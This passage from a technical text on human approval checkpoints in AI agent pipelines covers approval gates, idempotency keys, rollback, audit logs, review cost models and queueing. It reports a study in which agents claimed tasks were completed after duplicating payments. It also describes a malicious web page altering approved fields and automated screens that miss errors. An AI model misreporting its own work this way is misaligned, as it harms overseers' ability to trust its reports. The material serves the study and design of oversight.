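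A malicious web page can also change a hidden field after the user has clicked "approve". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes recording the recipient and amount at the moment of approval and comparing them with the request as it leaves the browser. The same comparison is useful when a reviewer edits a proposal. In LangGraph, her answer can replace the recipient or subject of an email before it goes out, and the runtime then has to make sure the agent sends the email as she edited it.

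### While the request waits

In Cloudflare's examples, the service schedules a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24 hours, but the code for both only prints a message, so a developer has to add the actual notifications. The service stops waiting after seven days. If nobody has answered by then, the guide suggests escalating the claim or rejecting it automatically.

This last part is easy to get wrong. The code in the guide's section on timeouts checks whether the answer is empty and, if so, ends the run with an error. The basic example earlier on the same page has no such check, and simply waits, logs the approver's name and processes the expense. If the wait ends with an empty answer, as the section on timeouts implies, the basic example would pay a claim that nobody had approved, which would make it a switch rather than a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

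LangGraph waits indefinitely, so a claim isn't paid just because nobody has answered, but it can be forgotten until the employee complains. SemaClaw keeps the session open whenever the user is active, so a slow answer doesn't end it. The agent stays ready to continue, but the request can still go out of date.

During a week's wait, the employee may change banks, or a colleague may pay the hotel directly. The fingerprint will not reveal either change, because the proposed payment is still the same. Cloudflare's example validates the claim before the wait and then processes that validated copy, which may be seven days old. A safer runtime would repeat the validation just before paying and ask for a new approval if anything relevant had changed. An expiry date limits how long the facts have to change, but a short one creates more work for reviewers who are away, and a claim can still go out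 of date within an hour of approval.

### Paying once

When a LangGraph run resumes, the interrupted step starts again from its first line. If that step emails the employee to confirm receipt of her claim and then pauses for approval, she gets the email twice. *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post by the developer Setu on LangChain's forum, describes this problem and considers splitting each such step in two, so that the earlier work is saved before the pause. Setu calls this "ceremony forced by the runtime", which is fair, but the extra step is worth adding if it prevents a duplicate payment.

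A harder case is when the runtime sends the approved payment and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this in 25,930 simulated episodes involving nine models and six services, including billing and email. The strongest models were instructed to act exactly once. When only the reply was lost, they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again, and duplicated it in only 0.5 percent of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 percent.

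Better reasoning can't solve the latter case. Li's proof compares two situations:

- The request got lost, and the payment will never happen.
- The request is slow, and the payment will happen after the agent's last check.

In both situations, the agent sees a timeout and then no payment in the list. To finish the task in the first, it eventually has to pay again. The second looks the same to the agent, so it pays again there too, and the employee receives £360. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest a request can take to arrive, and few services publish that limit.

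The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with the request. The service acts on each label at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the runtime can safely resend the request. When Li made every service support these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, so the runtime is better suited than the model to creating keys. When software attached the keys, agents completed 99 percent of episodes with each action done exactly once. Li injected the faults on purpose, so these rates don't measure how often real payments time out.

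*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. The window lets the pipeline pay the same employee the same amount next month, but a retry that falls into the next window gets a new key and is no longer protected against duplicate payment. For an approved payment, the approval request's number would probably be a better key, since one approval should lead to one payment.

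If the service offers no keys, the runtime can decline to retry. Wu and colleagues' runtime makes up to three attempts to look up table descriptions, which is harmless to repeat, but it never automatically repeats a query whose outcome is uncertain. Somebody then has to find out what happened, and asking the agent is not enough, because Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

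### Replanning and handing over control

Redirection requires the runtime to fit a change into partly finished work. Magentic-UI, the web agent with editable plans described earlier, does this in a loop. Before each instruction, its coordinating agent writes a short assessment of whether the current step is complete, whether the plan still works, and which agent should do what next. If the plan still works, the coordinator gives the next instruction. Otherwise, it drafts a new plan from the task, the steps so far and its assessment. The user must approve the new plan, as with the first.

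This gives the user a say whenever the model detects a problem. For problems that the model misses, she can pause the run herself, send a message or take over the browser. If the agent picks the wrong cost centre on the payment form, for example, she can pause it, correct the field and let it continue. The screen reminds her to tell the agent what she changed. Otherwise, the agent may work from an earlier view of the page and change the field back.

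The agent can also hand a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. Its instructions tell it to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording after using the system informally, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. An agent that asks only after everything else has failed rarely interrupts people, but it may spend a long time on the wrong approach before asking.

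*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes letting users send a change without pausing the agent. The runtime checks for new messages after every event and incorporates any that have arrived. Later tests address whether agents then follow the change correctly.

### What a correction makes invalid

Suppose the manager notices that the receipt was for €180, but the agent read it as £180. Correcting the currency invalidates only some of the work.

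| Result so far | After the correction |
|---|---|
| Hotel name and date | Still valid |
| Amount of £180 | Wrong; the agent has to convert it |
| Check against the limit for hotels | Needs repeating, because it used the wrong amount |
| Search for duplicate claims | Still valid if it compared receipt numbers, but not if it compared amounts |
| Approval | Void, because it was for a different payment |
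| Payment, if it has gone out | Too high; the company has to recover the difference |
| Email promising £180 | Already read; the employee needs a second email |

Zhai and colleagues propose a general rule for how far to go back. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those with an exact inverse, such as creating a file; those that someone can make up for, such as booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee; and those beyond repair, such as a settled payment. When a change arrives, the system looks for the earliest action from the last two classes that conflicts with it. The system goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed where possible, and plans the rest again. The cost of the change is

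*cost* = *compensation* + *abandoned work*,

and Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule minimises it. The proof assumes that going back further never makes either term smaller. It also assumes that the earlier part of a run is sound as long as its bookings, payments and similar actions are.

The expense claim violates the second assumption. If the payment is the first conflicting action, the rule returns to just before the payment and keeps the misread amount. The agent has the correction when it plans again and may well redo the conversion, but the rule doesn't require it to. The rule also reverses everything after the conflict, including an unrelated booking that was fine.

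A runtime could be more precise if it recorded which results each step had used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any kind of rollback.

Wu and colleagues track one such dependency. When a finished dashboard passes its test on live data, the runtime issues a receipt with a fingerprint of that exact version. If the agent rebuilds the dashboard, the receipt becomes void, and the runtime won't display the dashboard until it passes again. In one task, the agent passed the test three times, each time with a person's approval, but it rebuilt the dashboard after every pass and reached its 30-step limit without finishing. Voiding the receipt was correct, but the system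 also needed a rule for when the agent should stop.

### What a rewind leaves behind

A saved state lets people rewind a run and retry from an earlier point. (The next section covers how often to save, given the cost.) Rewinding restores the agent's earlier notes and plans, but it doesn't return money the agent has sent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that if the agent keeps notes from the abandoned attempt, some may describe a situation that no longer exists. Losing the record of a payment is more expensive for our company, because the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* adds that a restart can restore permissions the agent has already used. The runtime should therefore keep its list of used permissions outside the state it rewinds.

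Even files are harder to restore than they look. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. The system recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

A log of every edit meets only the first. A payment to an employee fails the second, because the company needs her or the bank to return the money. A published salary list fails the third.

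Undoing an agent's work can also erase what other people have added since. In small tests on local files, restoring the saved copy erased whatever a colleague had written after the agent's edit. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes unresolved. On a database, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added to it. The database then looked just as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only the first and last states would not have detected the lost row.

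It isn't obvious in advance which actions people can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for the tools in their registry. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft. In 67 cases, Sufi rated the action as harder to reverse than the draft had. This suggests that a developer's label of "reversible" is worth checking, though it doesn't measure how much experts disagree, because there was only one reviewer, who was also an author.

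When a step can't be undone exactly, a system can try to compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier designs. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate agent can reverse. Compensation may correct the balance without undoing all the harm. The employee might still have to explain to her bank why £360 arrived and £180 was then taken back. Li's benchmark therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

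*Cordon* (2026) therefore distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from messages and other outside effects, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. Delay is the most useful option for an approval process. The agent can read the receipt, convert the amount, fill in the form and draft the email, while the runtime holds the payment and the email until the manager has seen all of it. If the manager makes a correction, the agent has to repeat some work, but no payment has to be recovered.

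### A record of the decision

Six months later, an auditor may want to know why the company paid this claim. The runtime can keep the evidence, but designers have to decide before the first payment what to store, because they can't later reconstruct what was on a manager's screen.

| Item | For the expense claim | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Tool, account, amount and claim number, with their fingerprint | That the claim was genuine |
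| Evidence shown | The receipt, the limit for hotels and the text on the screen | That the reviewer looked at it |
| Decision | Who answered, when, and any edits | That she understood what she was approving |
| Reason | Her own words | That it was her real reason |
| Resulting action | The bank's reference, the amount and the time | That no second payment went out under another reference |

The reason for a decision is often the weakest entry in the log. In Cloudflare's example, someone who rejects an expense claim supplies a reason, but the code records "Expense approved" as the reason for every approval. The log would look complete even though no approver had explained anything. SemaClaw stores a rationale with each request, so an auditor can see how the system justified the action but not what the user thought of it.

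Recording more about the reviewer helps only up to a point. A reviewer who had the request open for 40 seconds may have read it carefully or been on the phone. An edit is better evidence of review than a click, because a manager who corrects the currency has evidently looked at the amount, though she may not have looked at the account number.

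## What cost models say about where to place a checkpoint

Pausing a run, saving its state and finding someone to answer all cost time and money, so a designer has to choose which steps deserve a checkpoint. A simple model of that choice needs five numbers:

- *c*, the cost of one review
- *p*, the probability that the case contains an error
- *d*, the detection rate
- *r*, the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer catches
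- *L*, the loss from an error that she misses

### The expected cost of one check

Every case costs *c* to review. If there is an error, the reviewer either catches it, and someone repairs it at cost *r*, or she misses it, and the loss is *L*. The expected cost per case is therefore

*c* + *p* [*d r* + (1 − *d*) *L*].

Without a check, it is *pL*. Comparing the two shows that the check pays when

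*c* < *p d* (*L* − *r*).

In words, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance of catching an error multiplied by the saving from catching it. If catching the error no longer changes anything, *r* equals *L* and even a free review saves nothing. This fits the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) to put human checkpoints where the evidence shows that intervention can still change the outcome.

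Suppose one umbrella order in ten contains an error, a missed error costs £1,000 and a review costs £10. (These figures are invented, as are all others in this section that don't come from a named source.) With no check, the expected cost is £100 per order. A manager who reviews the forecast catches 75 percent of errors, and correcting one costs £20:

10 + 0.1 × (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 1,000) = £36.50.

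A manager who reviews the finished order catches only half, because the wrong number now sits among supplier terms and delivery dates. A repair costs £200, because the pipeline has to choose the supplier again:

10 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000) = £70.

The ranking changes with the assumptions:

| Expected cost per order | No check | Early check | Late check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £100 | £36.50 | £70 | £36.50 |
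| One order in 100 contains an error | £10 | £12.65 | £16 | £21.65 |
| The early reviewer catches only 10% of errors | £100 | £100.20 | £70 | £74.20 |
| Another 5% of orders go wrong after the early check | £150 | £86.50 | £100 | £66.50 |

When errors are rare, the store spends least by having no check, because it would otherwise pay for 100 reviews to find at most one error. Paying a poor reviewer can also lose money. In the third row, the early check costs £10 and saves £9.80, so the store would be slightly better off without it.

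A late check can also be better than an early one. With the figures in the first row, the late check would cost less if it caught more than about 92 percent of errors. That is possible where mistakes are obvious in the finished product. Measured detection rates by stage are in the next section.

In the first row, adding the late check to the early one costs £10 and saves £10. This assumes the second reviewer catches half of what the first one missed. She may well catch less, since the remaining errors are probably the harder ones.

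*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated checks in a setting where an agent tries again after every rejection. Each added check cuts the odds of an accepted result being wrong by the same factor. If a checker passes 25 percent of wrong results and 95 percent of right ones, an error rate of 10 percent falls to 2.8 percent after one check and 0.8 percent after two. This assumes that the checks err independently, which is not true of two managers who look at the same misleading sales chart.

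### False alarms and later errors

Reviewers also stop correct orders. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a share *f* of correct cases, and each objection costs *a* to sort out, the expected cost rises by

(1 − *p*) *f a*.

With *f* = 0.05 and *a* = £20, this adds only 90p to the cost of the early check. However, false alarms can outnumber real ones when errors are rare. If one order in ten has an error, 62.5 percent of the early reviewer's objections are justified. If one in 100 does, about 13 percent are, and colleagues may start to ignore her.

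Errors can also arise after the early check, for instance when the forecast is right but the agent picks a supplier that has gone bankrupt. If this happens in a further share *q* of cases, the early check can't catch it, and its expected cost rises by *qL*. The late check can catch it, so its expected cost rises by only *q* [*d r* + (1 − *d*) *L*]. With the figures above, the late check becomes cheaper than the early one when more than about 8.4 percent of orders go wrong between the two checks. At 5 percent, as in the last row of the table, having both is cheapest.

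Long pipelines leave more room for such errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain of agents where each handover loses 3 percent of what remains of the user's intent. Five handovers lose about 14 percent, and ten lose about 26 percent. A checkpoint at only the first step would miss most of this loss.

### Reviewing all cases, some or none

If all cases look alike and don't affect one another, the total cost changes linearly with the share of cases reviewed, so reviewing either all of them or none minimizes the cost.

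*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes when a mixture is better. If *a* is now the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *h a*(1 + *βa*).

The term *β* accounts for errors that spread because later unreviewed actions build on earlier ones. With *β* = 1.5 and harm at 0.3 times the cost of a review, the optimum is to review about 22 percent of actions. If harm rises to 0.8 times the cost, the optimum is about 92 percent. Leaving a few actions unreviewed does little harm, but each additional one can spread errors to more unreviewed work. The formula assumes that a review removes all harm from an action, so it overstates the value of an inattentive reviewer.

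The book also cites Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection is at most about 37 percent of the expected loss. It concludes that spending on controls should stay below about a third of the expected harm. That limit doesn't fit a single checkpoint very well. If our early review cost £50, it would be half the expected loss of £100, but the total would still fall to £76.50. Gordon and Loeb's result depends on assumptions about how each extra pound reduces the risk, whereas a company either has this checkpoint or doesn't.

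In practice, cases do not all look alike, so a pipeline can send a person only the suspicious ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, describe a version in which both reviewers are programs. A cheap decision model screens intermediate results, and a larger language model looks again at those the first one flags. In the notation used here, the share that goes to the second reviewer is

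*e* = *p d* + (1 − *p*) *f*,

where *d* and *f* are the screen's detection and false-alarm rates. If a screening costs *s* and a full review costs *c*, the review stage costs *s* + *e c* per case. That is less than reviewing everything when *s* < (1 − *e*) *c*. The screen lets through a share *p*(1 − *d*) of all cases with their errors, and the second reviewer never sees them.

The screen caught 95.3 percent of deliberately inserted errors in mathematics tasks and 91.3 percent in programming tasks, with false-alarm rates of 4.0 and 6.7 percent. Suppose a screen that costs 50p performed as well on umbrella orders as this one did on programming tasks. If one order in ten contains an error, the manager would review about 15 percent of the orders. If she catches 75 percent of the errors that reach her, the expected cost is £34.90, slightly less than when she reviews every order, although more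 errors get through. If one order in 100 contains an error, reviewing every order costs more than having no check, but reviewing only the flagged orders costs £4.54, less than half as much.

These totals depend heavily on the screen. Wang and colleagues also tried a small language model, which raised the fewest false alarms, almost none, but also caught the fewest inserted errors, only 61 percent in mathematics and 45 percent in programming. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of the cases a screen did not flag, to find out what it misses.

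When an agent's confidence determines which cases people review, two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* compared 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. To qualify for a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's confidence scores would therefore save reviewers about a quarter of the work.

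### When a sample afterwards is enough

The calculation above also applies to sampling. If checking an order costs more than it saves, checking 5 percent of the orders also loses money, though less. Sampling is worth more when the checked orders reveal something about the unchecked ones, such as a recurring fault.

Suppose the pipeline sends 1,000 orders a week and a fault in the forecasting data spoils 2 percent of them. Each week an auditor reviews 50 at random, at £10 each, and recognises a bad order 75 percent of the time. She has a 53 percent chance of finding the fault in the first week and a 95 percent chance within four weeks. The audit costs £500 a week, compared with £10,000 for reviewing every order. By the end of the fourth week, about 80 bad orders have gone out.

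Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of the harm the company can undo. If the supplier takes back unwanted umbrellas for a fee of £50, the fault costs an average of £1 per order, so a £10 check on every order costs more than it could save. If each bad order permanently loses the company £1,000, the average is £20 per order. The early check then costs less than waiting for an audit to find the fault, at £15.30 per order including the errors it misses.

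*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a general formula for an auditor who inspects *m* of *n* items each time and spots a fault in an inspected item with probability *d*. The chance of finding a particular fault within *k* audits is

1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*k*.

If each audit inspects 8 of 20 items at random, and an inspection detects a fault with probability *d* = 0.8, the chance of catching a given faulty item is 32 percent after one audit and 68.6 percent after three. Inspecting the riskier items more often raises the chance of catching a fault without more work, if the auditor knows which items are riskier.

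Some faults can't be seen in any single case. A supplier score may rank one small farm slightly too low every time, and each order would still look like a reasonable choice between similar offers. A manager at a checkpoint would approve them all, but an auditor with six months of orders could see that the farm never wins one. Later review is better at catching this kind of fault because the auditor sees many orders together, an advantage separate from any difference in cost.

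### Waiting for a reviewer

A checkpoint also delays the work behind it. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who can finish *μ* cases an hour and cases that arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour. If review times vary randomly too, in the particular way the model assumes, the average time from arrival to answer is

1/(*μ* − *λ*).

A reviewer who takes three minutes on average can do 20 reviews an hour. When 10 cases arrive each hour, waiting and review together take an average of 6 minutes per case. At 15 cases an hour they take 12 minutes, and at 19 they take 60. At 20 the queue keeps growing. A reviewer who handles 19 cases an hour is busy 95 percent of the time, so she has little spare time to clear the backlog that builds up after a few slow cases in a row.

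If each minute of delay costs £1, the cost of the early check on umbrella orders rises from £36.50 to £42.50 at 10 arrivals an hour, and to £96.50 at 19, barely below the £100 for no check. Screening also reduces delay. A pipeline with 100 orders an hour is too much for one reviewer, but if a screen sends her only 15 percent of them, the average delay is back to 12 minutes. An audit adds no delay because no orders wait for it.

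In the model, the reviewer's speed and detection rate are fixed, but people hurry when the queue grows. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review quality can suffer when requests become too frequent or reviewers are short of time. Suppose our reviewer speeds up to 25 cases an hour and her detection rate drops from 75 to 50 percent. At 19 arrivals, the average time falls from 60 minutes to 10, and the expected loss from errors rises by £24.50 per order. Hurrying saves money on these numbers, but it would lose money if a delay cost 40p a minute. In both cases, the manager would see the shorter queue but not the extra missed errors.

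### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent that can ask a question faces a similar choice. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

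Horvitz's rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. If *P* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

*P* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(act, unwanted).

The other two options have formulas of the same form. For an umbrella order, the utilities might be as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Manager wants the order | Manager doesn't want it |
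|---|---|---|
| Place the order | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

The agent should then do nothing if *P* is below 22 percent, ask if it is between 22 and 89 percent, and place the order if it is higher. If the manager is in a meeting, a question is more of a nuisance, and both utilities for asking might drop by 0.1. The range for asking then shrinks to between 33 and 78 percent, so in some cases where the agent would have asked, it should now do nothing, and in others it should place the order without asking. If an unwanted order would be a disaster, the threshold for placing the order rises instead.

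LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. It also tried to time its offers of help well, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help. When it couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An ordering agent could likewise prepare a draft order when it isn't sure about the quantity.

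The rule is only as good as the estimate of *P*, so the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in agents would undermine it. The stakes in LookOut were also low. A user can close a mistaken calendar window in a second, so Horvitz's examples of costs include a distracted user or a covered screen.

### Learning when to hand over

Horvitz's thresholds set how sure an agent should be before it acts, but they don't depend on where the person is likely to make mistakes. Learning to defer trains a system to decide each case itself or hand it to an expert, based on how well the system and the expert each perform. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem.

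Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train one function to predict the answer and another to decide whether the system or the expert should give it. The total loss is the system's cost on the cases it keeps plus the expert's cost on the cases handed over. If only mistakes count, the best policy hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best guess. Adding a cost for the expert's time makes handovers rarer.

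A more obvious method is to train the predictor first, estimate how reliable it and the expert are on each case, and give the case to whichever is more reliable. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail with an example in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases and a simple predictor could do well on the smaller one. A predictor trained on all the cases fits both groups badly. If it learns to predict and when to hand over cases at the same time, it can fit the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert. For umbrellas, a simple forecasting model might do better if it left festivals to the manager.

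The method needs examples with both the correct answer and the expert's decision, which many companies don't have. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were simulated. Once the system is in use, the manager decides only the cases it hands over, so the company learns little about how well she would decide the others.

Later work covers several experts, each with their own cost for each case, so a pipeline could choose whether to send a case to a buyer or an accountant. But these costs usually don't depend on how many cases are already waiting, so a system trained this way could keep sending cases to the best buyer until she takes an hour to answer each one.

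### How often to save the state

A saved state limits how much work a failure destroys, but saving takes time too. Young's note of 1974, *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, gave a rule for long computing jobs. (Computer scientists call a saved state a checkpoint, hence the title.) If saving takes time *C* and failures occur on average every *M*, the best interval between saves is about

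√(2*CM*).

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains the rule as a balance between two kinds of waste. If each save takes *C* minutes, saving every *T* minutes uses a share *C*/*T* of the time. If a failure occurs every *M* minutes on average and destroys half an interval of work, it wastes a share *T*/(2*M*). Total waste is smallest when the two shares are equal. If saving takes one minute and a failure occurs every 200 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, and each kind of waste takes 5 percent of the time. At 10 or 40 minutes, the total is 12.5 percent instead of 10, so a rough estimate of the best interval is usually good enough.

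Daly refined the rule to include the time a system is down, *D*, and the time it needs to recover, *R*. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives his version as

√(2*C*(*M* + *D* + *R*)) + *C*,

where the interval includes the save itself. Both versions are approximations that hold only if saving, downtime and recovery are all short compared with the time between failures.

*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) lists a constant failure rate and a constant saving time as further assumptions, and adds that *M* can be hard to estimate for a particular system. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) points out that the rule assumes the whole job returns to the last saved state. A pipeline that repeats only the steps affected by a mistake loses less work, so it may be able to save less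 often.

Checkpoint placement also depends on how quickly failures are detected. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, require detection to be much faster than the interval between saves, and find that if the detection delay is very long, the interval should be at least as long as the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* requires only that the delay be short compared with the time between errors. A company that discovers a misread receipt after three saves needs a copy from before the mistake, because the latest save contains the error.

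Zhao and colleagues adapt the rule to agents that make mistakes instead of crashing. A verifier checks the work every *k* steps, and if it finds an error, the agent repeats all *k*. If each step fails with probability *ε* and a check takes as much work as *v* steps, the best *k* is roughly √(*v*/*ε*). The rule for crashes has an extra 2 under the root because a crash destroys only half the stretch on average, while an error here means redoing all of it.

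They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. The measured error rate was 4.9 percent per step, and they counted each check as 0.874 steps of work, the amount measured when asking the model to verify an answer. With these values, the formula puts a check about every 4 steps. On 100 new chains, checking every 4 steps took the least work of the policies that met the reliability target, at 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as predicted. The result supports the arithmetic more than its use for payments, because the checks came from a program that always had the right answer and repeating a calculation has no effect on the outside world.

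The rough formula is unreliable for human review. If a check costs as much as 100 steps and the error rate stays at 4.9 percent, the formula puts a check every 45 steps, but Zhao and colleagues' exact solution puts one every 17. A stretch of 45 steps nearly always contains an error, so the agent would have to redo it repeatedly, and the total cost would be almost twice as high as with checks every 17 steps.

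### Which inputs a company can measure

The cost of a review is easy to measure when a program does the reviewing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that 270 reviews cost $23.30 in model fees with Claude Opus, $8.77 with Sonnet and $1.23 with Haiku, or about 9 cents, 3 cents and half a cent each. These figures exclude cloud computing because nobody recorded its cost separately. When people do the reviewing, their time at the screen is only part of the work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that less supervision during a run moves the work elsewhere, because somebody still has to define the agent's authority beforehand, check the result and deal with disputes.

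Measuring **the error rate** requires someone to determine the right answer for a random sample of real cases. Wang and colleagues note that tests with inserted errors can't measure this rate, because the experimenter decides how many errors to insert.

**The detection rate** (*d*) has to be measured on cases with known errors, as in the test with fake proposals described earlier. Reviewers' own impressions are not a reliable substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. Nor can *d* be inferred from approval rates, as the records of deployed systems discussed later show.

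**The repair cost** can be measured for the agent's part of the work, but the average can mislead. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovering from errors, the median first correction took one or two calls to the agent. That figure covers one group of models and only the runs that reached a correction. It leaves out the runs that never reached one, which may need the most work to repair. The users were also simulated, so the results don't measure a person's effort.

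**The loss from a missed error** is the hardest to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the parameters of its cost formula "are not estimated anywhere", and calls for measurements of harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment. A company may also count only its own losses. If a farmer loses her contract because of a wrong supplier score, the supermarket may lose nothing, so its estimate of *L* is close to zero and no checkpoint seems worthwhile. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore lists effects on people other than the user as a separate reason for a checkpoint, alongside high uncertainty and consequences that are hard to reverse.

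*READY or Not* does not require a value for *L*. The company sets a reliability target, and the method looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it, then tests that policy on new cases. If nobody has measured how often reviewers get the escalated cases right, the method can calculate the lowest success rate at which the policy would still meet the target. A manager may find it easier to judge whether her team resolves 80 percent of difficult cases than to estimate what a wrong answer costs. But escalated cases are often harder than average, so the team's overall success rate may overstate how well it handles them.

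The method is also easier to apply to late checkpoints. When people review only finished work, a company can store the agent's results once and test different review policies on them. A correction in the middle of a run changes what the agent does next, so the company has to run or simulate the pipeline again for each policy.

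## Checks along the way against a check at the end

Cost models don't show how much a reviewer can detect at each stage, or whether a correction there improves the result. In the experiments below, researchers measured both, but they used programs and language models as reviewers, not humans.

### Wrong numbers in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. The researcher agent is the only one that sees the company filings, and it extracts figures from them. An analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency.

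They ran the pipeline on 140 questions and inserted 346 errors right after the first step, changing most of the amounts by 15 to 40 percent. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 percent from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text.

One experiment measured how many of the errors in each agent's output a detector could find. GPT-4o judged the output without access to the filings, while a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

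| Output of | GPT-4o | Comparison program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst starts calculating. To find the error in "a rise of 8.3 percent", a detector has to work back to the original figures.

Another experiment ran the whole pipeline in three ways: with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a check (or gate) at each of the three handoffs. The checks were programs that compared numbers with reference values. At a handoff, the program also marked any wrong number and instructed the next agent to use the corrected one.

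| | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first gate alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9 percent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens.

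### Timing and the power to correct

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the end check differed from the gates in more than its timing. It could detect errors but could not correct the report or send it back, so it could not reduce the number of surviving errors. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is presumably due to chance.

The quality scores have a similar problem. The reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than those without, although the same pipeline wrote both. If chance alone can move the score that much, it is hard to know how much of the gap between 4.44 and 3.93 is due to the gates, though some of it probably is. For 87 of the 266 errors that the gates caught, the wrong number disappeared but a later agent failed to put in the right one. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report about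 the false $71.2 billion could score higher than an accurate report with a missing number.

The detection experiment is better evidence about timing because it used the same detectors throughout and did not involve correction. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 points between the first output and the last. But when Singh and Pawar gave the first output to other models, detection ranged from 51.4 percent for a Llama 3 model to 87.0 percent for a Qwen model. So in their data, the choice of detector mattered at least as much as the timing. The comparison program still found two thirds of the errors at the end. Many fewer errors might have survived if it could have returned the reports containing those errors for revision, but the study did not test this.

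The inserted errors also favour the first gate. All 346 arose in the first step, so a gate right after it had a chance to catch every one. In ordinary use, later steps can also introduce errors that the first gate would miss, such as when an analyst agent divides by the wrong year's figure or a writer mixes up two companies.

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive. They multiply the shares that escape each gate:

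*s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

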